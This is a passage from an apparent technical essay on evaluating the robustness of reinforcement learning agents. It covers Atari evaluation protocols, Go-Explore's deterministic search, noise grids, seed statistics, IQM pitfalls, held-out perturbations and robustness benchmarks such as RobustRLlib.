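With the same 30-minute limit, the new rules lowered the median by 1.59 percentage points. The difference between DQN and Rainbow under a single protocol was 1.8 points. Someone who compared a new agent's score with Rainbow's published score under a different protocol could therefore mistake a change of rules for an improvement almost as large as the one from DQN to Rainbow, or miss a real improvement of that size.

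The 1.59 points don't measure the effect of noise alone, because the new rules also gave the agent all 18 joystick actions and hid the loss of lives during training. Scoring changed too: the original paper reported the best policy found during training, while Toromanoff and colleagues averaged 100 consecutive training episodes. They trained five seeds on 14 of the 61 games but only one on the rest, because a single seed on the full benchmark took about a year of GPU time.

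Changing the time limit can change agents' scores without changing their ranking. Toromanoff and colleagues also built a new agent, Rainbow-IQN, whose median score beat Rainbow's with both a 5-minute limit (2.61% to 2.35%) and a 30-minute limit (2.81% to 2.61%). But if we compare Rainbow-IQN's 5-minute result with Rainbow's 30-minute result, the two agents tie at 2.61%.

A time limit can also hide the effects of noise. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score depends mostly on how long the game lasts. Several leading agents had almost the same score there because they all reached the limit. Moderate noise would barely change such a score, even if it brought the agent much closer to losing. Before calling a policy robust, an evaluator should check that its score wasn't already at the maximum the time limit allows.

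### Go-Explore's two phases

Go-Explore, a method from Uber AI Labs, turned the choice between deterministic and random games into a public dispute. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) introduced it for games where random actions almost never earn a reward. In Pitfall, only 32 rewards are spread over 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points, so most algorithms learn to stand still.

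Go-Explore first searches the deterministic game without any neural network. It groups similar game states into cells, for instance by shrinking each screen image to 11 by 8 grey pixels, and stores the best route it has found to each cell. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it by restoring the saved state of the emulator.
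3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Store any new cells, and replace the route to a known cell if the new one is better.

The result is a list of button presses, much like the Brute's. Lehman and colleagues describe these routes as brittle, and even a few idle frames at the start can ruin them. The next phase, which they call robustification, uses the routes to train a neural network that reacts to the screen. The agent starts near the end of a recorded route and trains until it scores at least as well as the recording did from there. The starting point then moves back towards the beginning of the game, and training continues.

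In November 2018, the team reported an average of 35,410 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,347 for the best earlier algorithm. A version whose cells used domain knowledge, such as the room number and the keys held, averaged 469,209. This version also averaged more than 21,000 on Pitfall, where the team knew of no earlier algorithm that had scored above zero. All these networks trained and played with up to 30 random no-ops at the start, but without sticky actions.

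### The dispute over the first scores

Two days later, The Register (2018) reported that some people were not convinced, because the method worked by exploiting the game's determinism. Lehman and colleagues responded in an update that separated how much randomness a test should have from whether training must have it too.

On the first point, they agreed that tests should include randomness and that sticky actions were a stronger test than no-ops. They tested the existing networks with sticky actions, then repeated the robustification phase with them. The search phase was deterministic throughout.

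| Game and version | Robustified and tested with no-ops | Robustified with no-ops, tested with sticky actions | Robustified and tested with sticky actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, domain knowledge | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Pitfall, domain knowledge | Over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

The update lists 19,540 and 72,543 in the opposite order, evidently by mistake, because that order would mean sticky actions had doubled the score of the version without domain knowledge.

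The critics were right that the first scores depended on mild test conditions. Under harsher ones, the networks lost 45% of their score on Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge, 85% with it, and about 78% on Pitfall. Even the lowest scores still beat the earlier records the team had cited. A robustification phase with the right noise recovered most of the loss in two of the three cases.

The search had collected over 60,000 points on Pitfall, but at first robustification produced reliable networks only from routes worth about a third of that. Noise may not have been the main obstacle, because some rooms in Pitfall look identical, and Lehman and colleagues suspected that the network needed to act differently in rooms it couldn't tell apart. The first full paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), reported a higher average of almost 60,000, but the team still could not make the longest routes robust.

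In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) tested an improved version of Go-Explore with both sticky actions and no-ops. They counted earlier results as records only if those tests had also used sticky actions. Go-Explore beat the average human score on all 11 difficult games and the previous record on all but Freeway, where both reached the maximum. With domain knowledge, it averaged 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge and 102,571 out of a possible 112,000 on Pitfall.

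In seven of the 11 games, the robust networks with noise outscored the deterministic search. Each network had learned from the routes of ten separate searches, and its training was better than the search at collecting small rewards along the way, so the higher scores don't show that noise made the games easier.

### May training be deterministic if testing is random?

Lehman and colleagues argued that many real problems have simulators, which can usually be made deterministic. Current RL methods need so much experience, and make so many dangerous mistakes while learning, that most of them will train in simulators anyway. In their view, if a trained robot reliably finds survivors after a disaster, it shouldn't matter that its training began without noise. They acknowledged that a program that learns directly in the real world can't avoid noise this way, and proposed separate benchmarks for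 training in simulators and training in the real world.

Toromanoff and colleagues' SABER protocol requires the same conditions in training and testing, which they considered closer to realistic tasks. Comparing an algorithm that has to explore with sticky actions to one that can explore without them may also be unfair, because the first is solving a harder problem.

Another objection is that a deterministic search can find a route that depends on luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a safe overpass some distance away. A search that saves its progress can retry each lane until it finds a gap. If there are six lanes and a random attempt to cross each one succeeds 20% of the time, the search needs about 30 attempts in total, whereas without saved states only one complete crossing in 15,625 would succeed. The search then discards the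 overpass because it is longer. This repeats the mistake of the robot that chose the route beside the drop, but here robustification may fail entirely, since there may be no reliable way through the traffic.

Ecoffet and colleagues report that this was not a major problem in their experiments. They also built a version of Go-Explore that never restores a saved state and instead trains a policy to return to each cell, with sticky actions on from the beginning. With domain knowledge, this version averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, still beating earlier algorithms and the average human.

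These scores are about an eighteenth and a fifth of those of the version with a deterministic search, but the two versions differ in more than noise. The deterministic search could restore saved states, which is also possible in a noisy simulator. Counting its ten searches, that version also used more frames, about 20 billion on Montezuma's Revenge and 25 billion on Pitfall, compared with 12 and 10 billion for the version that trained with noise throughout.

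Whether deterministic training is acceptable depends on the claim. If the claim is that a finished policy tolerates sticky actions, a test with sticky actions is the right evidence, however the policy was produced. If the claim is that one learning algorithm is better than another, both need the same access to the simulator. A results table should therefore show whether each method trained without noise and whether it could restore saved states.

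### A grid of training noise and test noise

The three columns of Go-Explore scores are part of a grid that every comparison should include. Let J(τ, σ) be a method's average return after training with noise τ and testing with noise σ. The loss of a policy trained without noise has two parts:

J(0, 0) − J(0, σ) = [J(0, 0) − J(σ, σ)] + [J(σ, σ) − J(0, σ)].

The first bracket is the loss that remains after training with the right noise, so it estimates how much harder the noise makes the task. The second is the loss that such training removes, so it measures how fragile the original policy was.

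For Go-Explore, the no-op condition serves as the zero-noise baseline. Without domain knowledge, sticky actions lowered the network's score on Montezuma's Revenge by 15,870 points, and fragility accounted for 14,296 of those points (90%). With domain knowledge, fragility accounted for only 53% of the drop. The rest may reflect a harder task or unfinished training, since Lehman and colleagues said that more training could raise these scores a little.

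The table is missing one combination, J(σ, 0), the score of a policy trained with sticky actions and tested without them. This score would show whether training with noise makes a policy too cautious for the environment without noise.

Testing every combination of training and test noise takes less compute than it might seem, because only a change in training noise requires new training runs. With three training noise levels, four test noise levels and ten seeds, each method needs 30 training runs, and each trained policy is then evaluated at all four test levels.

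### Robustness curves

Each row of the grid gives a robustness curve, which plots a policy's return against the size of the perturbation, σ. If two methods' curves cross, a single point can be misleading, and the range in which each method leads is more useful. Suppose method A's return is 900 − 1,500σ and method B's is 700 − 500σ. The curves cross at σ = 0.2, so A does better in a test at 0.1 but worse in a test at 0.3. If the evaluator estimates realistic noise at 0.1, and half and double that value are also plausible, A is at least as good as B over the whole range from 0.05 to 0.2.

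The curves should show returns, not only percentages of the noise-free score. A policy whose return falls from 1,000 to 700 loses 30%, and one whose return falls from 600 to 570 loses 5%. The second policy is less sensitive to noise, but the first has the higher return both with and without it.

Performance doesn't have to fall steadily as noise increases, either. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared methods that infer from an expert's behavior which actions or places the expert avoids. Noise did little harm up to a threshold, and sometimes it helped. A plausible reason is that noise makes these methods infer stricter limits, which keep the robot further from the forbidden area. The noise sweep therefore has to continue until at least one method clearly fails.

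### Equal tuning

Every learning method has settings such as the learning rate, and the best values may change with the noise. If researchers tune their own method on a noisy game but run its competitors with settings chosen for a deterministic one, part of any advantage comes from the tuning.

Toromanoff and colleagues' comparison of Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN is somewhat unfair to Rainbow because they tuned only Rainbow-IQN. Rainbow-IQN performed poorly with Rainbow's value for one setting, so they tried four other values on five games and kept the best. They ran Rainbow with its published settings, which its designers had used without sticky actions. Rainbow-IQN clearly needed some tuning, but a search of the same size for Rainbow would have made the comparison fairer.

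Reporting the best of several attempts inflates the score even if all the attempts are equally good. Suppose an evaluator measures ten equally good saved versions of a network, each with a standard error of 3%. The one with the highest score will look about 4.6% better than it is, on average. Ecoffet and colleagues avoided this bias by selecting the best saved network with 100 test episodes per candidate and then measuring it again with 1,000 new episodes. Evaluators should likewise tune all methods at one agreed noise level and keep the other levels for the final test.

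### The same random draws for each method

If one method happens to face stronger pushes than the other, the comparison becomes less precise. An evaluator can prevent this by giving both methods the same starts and the same sequence of random numbers. If X and Y are their returns in the same episode, with equal standard deviations s and correlation ρ, the difference has a standard deviation of

s√(2(1 − ρ)).

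If each method's episode returns have standard deviation s = 100, the difference between two methods' returns has standard deviation 141 when the episodes are unrelated and 63 when the returns have correlation ρ = 0.8. With that correlation, estimating the mean difference to the same precision takes a fifth as many episodes.

The program needs a separate random number generator for the noise. If the policy draws its actions from the same generator, two policies that draw different numbers of random values will soon face different pushes. The benefit also shrinks as an episode goes on, because a push at step 200 may hit one robot when it is on its left foot and the other when it is in the air. The evaluator should calculate ρ from the results instead of assuming it is high.

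### Training seeds and evaluation episodes

Papers sometimes report "500 evaluations" without explaining that these are 100 episodes from each of five trained policies. Episodes show how much luck affects one policy, while seeds show how much luck affects training. With S seeds and E episodes per seed, the standard error of a method's average score is

√(σ_s²/S + σ_e²/(S · E)),

where σ_s is the standard deviation between the true averages of different policies, and σ_e the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. The table uses σ_s = 20 and σ_e = 30.

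| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 4.7 |

Using four times as many seeds halves the standard error, but running ten times as many episodes barely reduces it. If the evaluator treated the 500 episodes in the first row as independent, the standard error would come out as 1.6, less than a fifth of the correct value.

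In a noise-free test from a fixed start, a deterministic policy repeats the same episode, so σ_e is zero and extra episodes add no information. This is why the first point of a robustness curve often has a tiny error bar. The error bar should still include the variation between training seeds.

### When no failures occur

Suppose a robot walks through 20 noisy episodes without a fall. If the true chance of a fall is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)²⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

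p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only fall rates above about 14%. For a larger number of episodes n, all without a fall, the limit is about 3/n. It takes 299 episodes without a fall to rule out a rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

The same formula applies to training. If all five training runs produce a reliable policy, up to 45% of future runs could still fail. After ten successful runs the limit is 26%, and after 30 it is about 10%. Few RL papers train enough policies to estimate the rate of rare failures well. Ecoffet and colleagues did, using a simulated robot arm that had to place an object on a shelf. Two of their 200 robustification runs failed, so the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is roughly 0.1% to 3.6%.

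### Several noise levels, several chances to win

A robustness curve gives a method several chances to look better than its competitor by luck, as in the earlier example of an evaluator who tried five noise levels. A statistical test at each level helps, but if each of the five has a 5% chance of a false win and the results are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of noise levels. With five tests at 1%, the total chance of a false win is just under 5%. This is stricter than necessary if the same policies go through every test, because their results at neighbouring levels will be similar. Another option is to choose one comparison in advance, such as the average difference between the two curves over a fixed range, and treat the results at individual levels as descriptive.

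Testing more games has the same effect. If two equally good agents play 60 Atari games and the evaluator tests each game at the 5% level, about three games will show a significant difference by chance.

### How the interquartile mean hides failures

RL papers often summarise their results with the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the runs, as the EWoK paper did. This makes sense when there are few runs, because a single lucky one can distort an ordinary mean. In a robustness test, however, the IQM leaves out the lowest quarter of runs, which may contain the failures the evaluator is looking for.

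Suppose 20 training runs of a method each produce a policy. A policy scores 900 if it stays upright despite the noise and 50 if it falls over. More of the policies fall over as the noise increases.

| Failed runs | Mean | IQM | Mean of the worst quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 20 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 of 20 | 815 | 900 | 560 |
| 4 of 20 | 730 | 900 | 220 |
| 5 of 20 | 688 | 900 | 50 |
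| 6 of 20 | 645 | 815 | 50 |
| 10 of 20 | 475 | 475 | 50 |

The IQM stays at 900 until more than a quarter of the runs fail, so its robustness curve is flat even when the ordinary mean has fallen by almost a quarter. A competitor that scores 850 in every run would have a lower IQM than this method, even if a fifth of this method's policies failed.

The problem can be worse with several tasks. Researchers often convert the scores to a common scale, pool the runs from all tasks, and calculate a single IQM. With four tasks and five seeds per task, a method that fails every time on one task has five failures out of 20, and the IQM removes them all. The median can also stay high when almost half of the runs fail.

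The IQM can leave out failures, depending on how they are spread across training runs. If each of the 20 policies falls in 20% of its episodes, every run averages 730, so the mean and the IQM are both 730. If four policies always fall and the other 16 never do, the mean is still 730, but the IQM is 900. A large difference between the mean and the IQM therefore suggests that a few training runs went badly wrong.

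A paper that uses the IQM should also report the ordinary mean, the mean of the worst quarter, and the number of failed runs out of the total, separately for each task and noise level. It should define failure before the test, for example as a fall or a return below half of the nominal score. With 20 runs or fewer, it can also plot every run.

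## Testing against perturbations not used in training

A policy can have a flat robustness curve because it was trained on the same noise used in the test. A method that trains with noise of size σ searches for the policy with the highest J(π, P_σ), and a test with the same noise estimates that same quantity. The random draws in the test are new, but they come from a distribution sampled thousands of times during training, so the test measures how well training worked. To find out whether the policy can handle unfamiliar perturbations, the evaluator needs held-out ones, which the researchers used neither to train the policy nor to tune the method.

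A perturbation can be new in size or in kind. Take the robot beside the drop again, with an error factor of 0.9. It trains with Gaussian noise of 1 cm per step, so its error settles at about 2.3 cm. Suppose it learns to walk 6.9 cm from the edge, three times that error.

- With the training noise, the robot is past the edge on 0.13% of steps.
- With noise of twice the size, it is past the edge on 6.7% of steps.
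- If a steady wind adds 1 cm towards the edge at every step, the average error grows to 10 cm and the robot walks off.

The wind is no stronger than the training noise. The policy fails because it learned a margin that suits disturbances that average out.

### Agents that memorise mazes and tolerate noise

Atari researchers added noise partly because they had no separate test games. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) examined whether noise can replace a test set as a way to detect overfitting, which means doing well on the training examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

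Their agents moved through small grid mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones. The best possible score was 2.1 in every maze. Each agent trained on a fixed collection of 10 to 10,000 mazes, and the researchers then tested it on mazes it had never seen. In a second experiment, they randomly made each object's reward positive or negative in each training maze, so an object could be good in one maze and bad in the next. There was no rule to learn, so an agent could score well only by memorising individual mazes. The table shows the average score of the three best agents with convolutional networks, the usual type for images, on the simplest mazes.

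| Training mazes | Training score | Score on new mazes | Training score, random signs | Score on new mazes, random signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The first column of scores is the same in every row, although the agents range from useless to perfect on new mazes. The agents could also almost completely memorise 1,000 mazes with random signs.

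Zhang and colleagues then added noise during training, using random starting positions, sticky actions at a probability of 0.25, or both. Scores on new mazes improved a little, but the agents still fitted the random signs almost perfectly. They also trained agents without noise and added it only when testing them on the training mazes. Agents that failed in new mazes still scored highly in this test. At every level of stickiness the researchers tried, agents trained on 10 mazes scored almost the same as agents trained on 10,000.

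The Brute collapsed under the same noise because it had stored a sequence of actions. These agents were closed-loop, so when a repeated action moved them a square off their path, they could see where they were and find the way from there. Sticky actions can therefore expose a policy that depends on exact repetition, but not one that has learned to solve only ten mazes. Zhang and colleagues recommend separate training and test sets even when the environment is noisy.

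The mazes are simple, and an unseen maze is a new task, a different challenge from a heavier robot or a slippery floor. The result shows that a policy can comfortably pass a noise test and still fail when something else changes, but it doesn't show that noise is useless in training. In continuous control, *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by a different Zhang, reported that overfitting was more prominent when agents observed natural images.

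### Where the mass and friction tests come from

Many papers on simulated robots test robustness by changing the mass of the torso and the friction of the floor. They usually follow *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a method known as RARL. RARL trains two networks alternately. One controls the robot, while the other, the adversary, applies forces to chosen parts of its body and earns reward when the robot does badly. The adversary pushes the foot of the hopper, and the torso and both feet of the cheetah.

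Pinto and colleagues reasoned that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. A rougher floor, for instance, resembles a force on the foot against the direction of motion. A robot that has learned to withstand hostile forces should therefore also cope with a floor it has never walked on. To test this, they trained 50 policies per task with the standard mass and friction, then changed one or both. Performance fell much less for RARL policies than for policies from TRPO, the algorithm RARL builds on, and RARL policies scored higher for most combinations of mass and friction.

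Varying mass and friction was a strictly held-out test for RARL, because its adversary could only apply forces during training. For EPOpt, an earlier method that varied both parameters during training, the same test would have measured performance on a known distribution. Pinto and colleagues also ran an easier test, in which they trained a new adversary against each finished policy. RARL again performed better, but they attributed this to its training against similar adversaries.

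Pinto and colleagues left the swimmer out of these tests because changes in mass and friction hardly affected it. That was sensible, but it shows how much freedom an evaluator has in choosing tasks. Someone who kept the swimmer could have reported that ordinary training was already robust.

### The benefits and risks of a shared test

Reusing an established test limits this freedom. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, changed the hopper's torso mass and friction expressly because Pinto's group had done so, which kept them from picking parameters that suited their method. (They had tested RMBPO, their earlier method, on the same parameters.)

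The new method from Herremans and colleagues adds a planner to a trained policy at test time, without changing the policy. The planner simulates a few steps ahead with a learned model, shifts each predicted state in the direction that lowers its value most, and chooses actions that still work despite the shifts. With five training seeds and 20 episodes per policy, the method reduced the loss of performance in every test. Pinto's group had not used the simulated arm Reacher, so Herremans and colleagues had to choose which of its parameters to vary, and they chose joint damping and gear ratio. On Reacher, planning without the shifts produced a significant part of the gain.

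The disadvantage of a shared test is that a whole field can tune its methods to it, even if no single policy trains on it. Researchers drop ideas that fail when torso mass changes and publish ideas that succeed, so the surviving methods really do handle changes in torso mass, but whether they handle other perturbations is unknown. Luck also inflates the best of many published scores, just as it inflates the best of several saved networks. Running more seeds reduces that error but doesn't remove the effect of selecting ideas on the same test.

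Researchers can tune on a test without running it, by choosing settings from published results. Herremans and colleagues also plotted their method's performance under changes in torso mass for several limits on the planner's shifts. It did well with limits from 0.045 to 0.075 and worse at 0.12. Anyone who picks a limit from that graph has tuned on changes in torso mass, the standard test, and needs a different test to measure robustness.

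An evaluator can address both concerns by running two tests. Changing mass and friction makes the new result comparable with older ones. Testing against another perturbation, drawn at random from a published list after the method is final, gives an estimate of robustness that nobody could have tuned for.

### Training without noise and testing with it

A study of entropy regularisation shows how to set up such a test and how hard it is to keep the test conditions out of training. The entropy of a policy in a state,

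H = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s),

measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action, and at most log n if there are n actions. Entropy-regularised methods such as SAC maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ · (rₜ + α · Hₜ) ],

where the temperature α sets how much entropy is worth. Researchers usually value the entropy term because it encourages exploration. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, argue that it also keeps a policy away from danger.

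Their explanation uses a small grid with a cliff. An agent in the open has four safe actions and can collect an entropy of up to log 4 = 1.39 per step. Next to the cliff only three actions are safe, so the limit is log 3 = 1.10. At α = 4, the agent therefore loses up to 1.15 points of entropy bonus for each step along the edge, while the task itself deducts only 1 point per step. Higher temperatures push the preferred path further from the cliff. This works only if the penalty for falling is large enough, because otherwise the agent would treat jumping as one more option.

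The researchers then trained SAC at ten different temperatures on a hopper task with a penalty for falling and no noise added to the environment. At test time, they always used the policy's most likely action and added a random number between −ε and ε to each motor command, which ranges from −1 to 1. The table shows how often the hopper finished an episode without falling, averaged over 25 training seeds with 100 episodes each.

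| Temperature α | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 93% | 76% | 44% | 19% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 95% | 70% | 37% | 23% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% | 58% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 89% | 85% | 85% | 78% | 60% | 48% |

Without noise, the policies with α = 0.1 and α = 0.8 look similar. At ε = 0.4, the policy with α = 0.8 is more than twice as likely to stay up. The researchers found the same pattern with a pendulum.

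Returns fell as the temperature rose, which the success rates don't show. The hoppers moved more slowly, and some training runs at high temperatures produced a hopper that stood still and collected the reward for staying upright. A motionless hopper counts as a full success in the table. The averages also hide large differences between seeds. At α = 1 and ε = 0.8, the standard deviation across seeds was 41 percentage points, so some policies almost always succeeded and others almost always failed.

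The noise in this test may not have been entirely new to the policies. SAC samples its actions at random during training, and a higher temperature makes them more random. The policies with α = 0.8 had therefore trained with much more variable motor commands than those with α = 0.1, even though nobody added noise to the environment. Massiani and colleagues describe the property they want as safety under action noise "stronger than that seen at training". The test noise differed from the training noise in size, but only partly in kind. Changing the hopper's mass or delaying its commands would show whether the extra distance from danger helps more generally.

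### Several kinds and sizes at once

Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies on three kinds of held-out perturbation, each at five sizes: noisy observations, random actions, and physical parameters that change by up to 50% at the start of an episode. Their method trains against a KL uncertainty set and enlarges the set's radius as the policy improves. They compared it with ordinary PPO, a large fixed radius and other schedules for the radius. The table shows average returns for the walker over five seeds when a random action sometimes replaces the chosen one.

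| Chance of a random action | PPO | Fixed radius | Linear schedule | SPACE schedule | Self-paced (new method) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,048 | 426 | 667 | 1,020 | 1,085 |
| 20% | 651 | 341 | 516 | 709 | 697 |
| 30% | 453 | 264 | 428 | 495 | 479 |
| 40% | 350 | 167 | 353 | 371 | 378 |
| 50% | 258 | 101 | 293 | 264 | 282 |

Three different methods lead depending on the size of the perturbation, so a paper that tested only one size could have reported any of them as the best. The confidence intervals of the top methods overlap, so the differences in ranking may be due to chance. The results are clearer for the fixed radius, the textbook way to make a policy robust. On the walker, it did worse than PPO in all 15 tests. On the cheetah, it scored slightly above PPO at all five sizes of physical change, but below it at all five sizes of observation noise.

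Averaged over all conditions, the new method's returns were 24.1% higher than those of the alternatives. That average depends on how many tests of each kind the researchers included.

### RobustRLlib's 273 perturbations

The broadest comparison so far is *RobustRLlib*, published in October 2026. Its main experiment covers 14 robust and six standard algorithms. Six of the robust ones learn online, by interacting with a simulator:

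- DR-SAC is SAC with domain randomisation of the robot's physical parameters, and is unrelated to the offline method of the same name.
- Two versions of RARL train against hostile forces.
- ATLA and ATLA-SA train against an adversary that falsifies observations.
- RSC rewrites past experience so that the policy doesn't rely on misleading correlations.

The other eight learn offline from recordings. Some estimate worst-case values, and others train on futures that a learned model generates.

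The researchers trained every method with five seeds, then froze the policies and ran each one for 20 episodes per condition, using the same episodes for all methods. The main experiment has 220 perturbations across walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. The researchers used another 44 to examine individual sources of disturbance on the hopper, and nine in tests with several disturbances at once.

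The 220 perturbations form four levels. In the walking tasks, level 1 multiplies gravity, the robot's body dimensions or the strength of its motors by 0.9 or 1.1, and level 4 multiplies them by 0.6 or 1.4. Both groups of methods, robust and standard, scored lower as the changes grew. The robust methods led throughout, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at level 1 to 5.1 at level 4, on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 is an expert.

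The same level is a bigger change in some tasks than in others. One robot arm has only 40% of its normal motor strength at level 1, which is a bigger change than level 4 in the walking tasks. Level 1 was also not new to DR-SAC, which trained on the walking tasks with parameters between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal values, so the level 1 test lies at the limits of its training range. DR-SAC is only one of 14 methods, but its curve should be read from level 2 onwards.

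The 10.3 points also include an advantage unrelated to robustness. Many robust methods build on a strong standard algorithm and would beat the average standard algorithm even without their robust component. Comparing each method with its own base algorithm is fairer.

| Type of method | Gain over the average standard algorithm | Gain over its own base algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online, changes the learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 |
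| Online, perturbs the simulator | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline, changes the data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, generates futures with a model | 9.8 | 2.5 |

The last type looks best in the first column, but most of its gain comes from its base algorithm, and the 95% interval for the remaining 2.5 points includes zero. Some entries in the second column come from a single method because not every method has a matching base algorithm. The online gains also come from an unequal comparison, since ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about five million steps, as their original papers specify, while the PPO policies they are compared with trained for two million.

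### Strengths that a method's purpose does not predict

The hopper tests perturb observations, actions, dynamics and latency (delays in sensing or acting) separately. DR-SAC, designed for changes in dynamics, performed best under those changes and also under delayed actions. ATLA-SA, designed for false observations, performed best under those and also under disturbed actions. Neither second strength was evident from the method's design. Among the offline methods, the best performer varied with the source of the perturbation. *RobustRLlib* concludes that a method's claimed target doesn't reliably predict where it performs best, and that the ranking depends on the task and the exact perturbation.

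The exact perturbation matters because one label can cover very different tests. Three of the hopper settings weaken the motors to 80% of their strength. In one, the motors stay at 80% throughout. In another, they decline steadily from 100% to 80% over 1,000 steps, which averages 90% over a full episode. In the third, they swing between 80% and 120%, which averages 100%. A policy that can't tolerate permanently weak motors might do well in the third test, while one that relies on steady timing might do badly.

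The researchers tested the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline one, RORL, against several disturbances, separately and together. Changed dynamics were the most harmful single disturbance for both the hopper and an arm that pushes an object. The next most harmful for the hopper was delay, which reduced its score by about two thirds because a late correction can make it fall. For the arm it was moving the goal, which reduced its score by a quarter. Combining all the disturbances did more damage than any one alone, and both methods fell below half of their nominal scores. Separate tests that each show a tolerable loss can therefore make a method look more robust than it is.

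### Settings borrowed from robotics

In the combined tests, the hopper's perturbation ranges come from OmniH2O (2024), a system for controlling humanoid robots, and most of the arm's come from a 2018 study by Peng and colleagues on transferring policies from simulation to a real arm. In the OmniH2O version, each episode multiplies the robot's mass by 0.81 to 1.17 and friction by 0.38 to 1.06, adds noise to the motors, delays actions by one or two steps, and pushes the torso every 625 steps.

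Settings borrowed from researchers who had to make a robot work are better than round numbers. But those researchers chose the ranges for training, so that a policy would still work when transferred to the robot. The ranges are informed guesses and may be deliberately wide. In the arm's settings, joint damping ranges from 0.02 to 1,800 times its normal value, a factor of 90,000, and no single arm varies that much.

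The settings also have to remain appropriate when applied to another robot. The hopper is pushed every 625 steps of 8 milliseconds, or every five seconds. This matches the interval in RobustRLlib's own humanoid task, whose training ranges come from the same source. The delays match less closely, lasting 20 to 60 milliseconds (one to three steps) on the humanoid but only 8 to 16 milliseconds (one or two steps) on the hopper.

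That humanoid task is a good model for held-out sizes, because the researchers list the training range and the test value side by side.

| Factor | Training range | Held-out test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mass of the robot's parts | 0.7 to 1.3 times normal | 1.5 times normal |
| Centre of mass | Up to 10 cm off | 15 cm off |
| Motor noise | 10% of the torque limit | 20% |
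| Action delay | 20 to 60 ms | 80 ms |

A second robot task shows why return alone is not enough. A simulated arm had to open a drawer under conditions outside the training ranges. PPO with domain randomisation and SPiDR, a method that also limits safety violations, both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. But SPiDR kept the strain on the arm's joints within the allowed limit in 84% of episodes, while PPO with domain randomisation exceeded the limit in every episode.

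### What the benchmarks perturb

An evaluator who doesn't want to build such tests can use an existing benchmark, but should check what it leaves out. According to the comparison in *RobustRLlib*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS, 2024) concentrates on changed dynamics in the usual simulated robots, while Robust-Gymnasium covers more sources of perturbation and more tasks. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which one to five simulated hands play the piano, and 216 of its 912 task settings test robustness.

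| Benchmark | What it perturbs | Delays | Combined disturbances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RRLS | Mainly dynamics | No | Partly |
| Robust-Gymnasium | Observations, actions, dynamics, rewards, appearance and goals | No | Yes |
| OmniPiano | Observations, actions, rewards, gravity, friction on the keys, starting pose of the hands | None listed | Yes |
| RobustRLlib | Observations, actions, dynamics, rewards, appearance and goals | Yes | Yes |

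A method that looks robust on the first three benchmarks may never have been tested with a delay, which cut the hopper's score by two thirds. The benchmarks are also not fully independent, since Shangding Gu is an author of all but RRLS.

The most harmful perturbations also differ between the benchmarks. In OmniPiano, PPO suffered most from disturbed actions and a shifted starting pose, while gravity and friction usually mattered less. In RobustRLlib's combined tests, changed dynamics did the most harm. A pianist's fingers have to hit narrow keys at the right moment, so small position errors matter a lot, whereas a hopper has to support its own weight. Xu and colleagues also compared PPO, SAC and three newer methods on *Clair de Lune* with noisy actions or rewards, and ordinary SAC was one of the two most robust.

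### Evidence from real robots

Simulated tests are useful for robotics only if they predict what happens on hardware, and sometimes they don't. On the quadruped with springs in its legs, for example, SAC performed better than the open-loop oscillators in simulation but worse on the real robot.

Measurements from hardware can also show whether the size of a simulated perturbation is realistic. RobustRLlib includes a large model that controls two robot arms from camera images and has to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The researchers used logs from the real robot to measure a delay of 83 milliseconds and a joint command error of 0.020 radians. Both correspond to level 2 of the four levels in their simulated test. Level 1 was therefore milder than normal operation on the real robot, and a test that stopped there would have been too easy.

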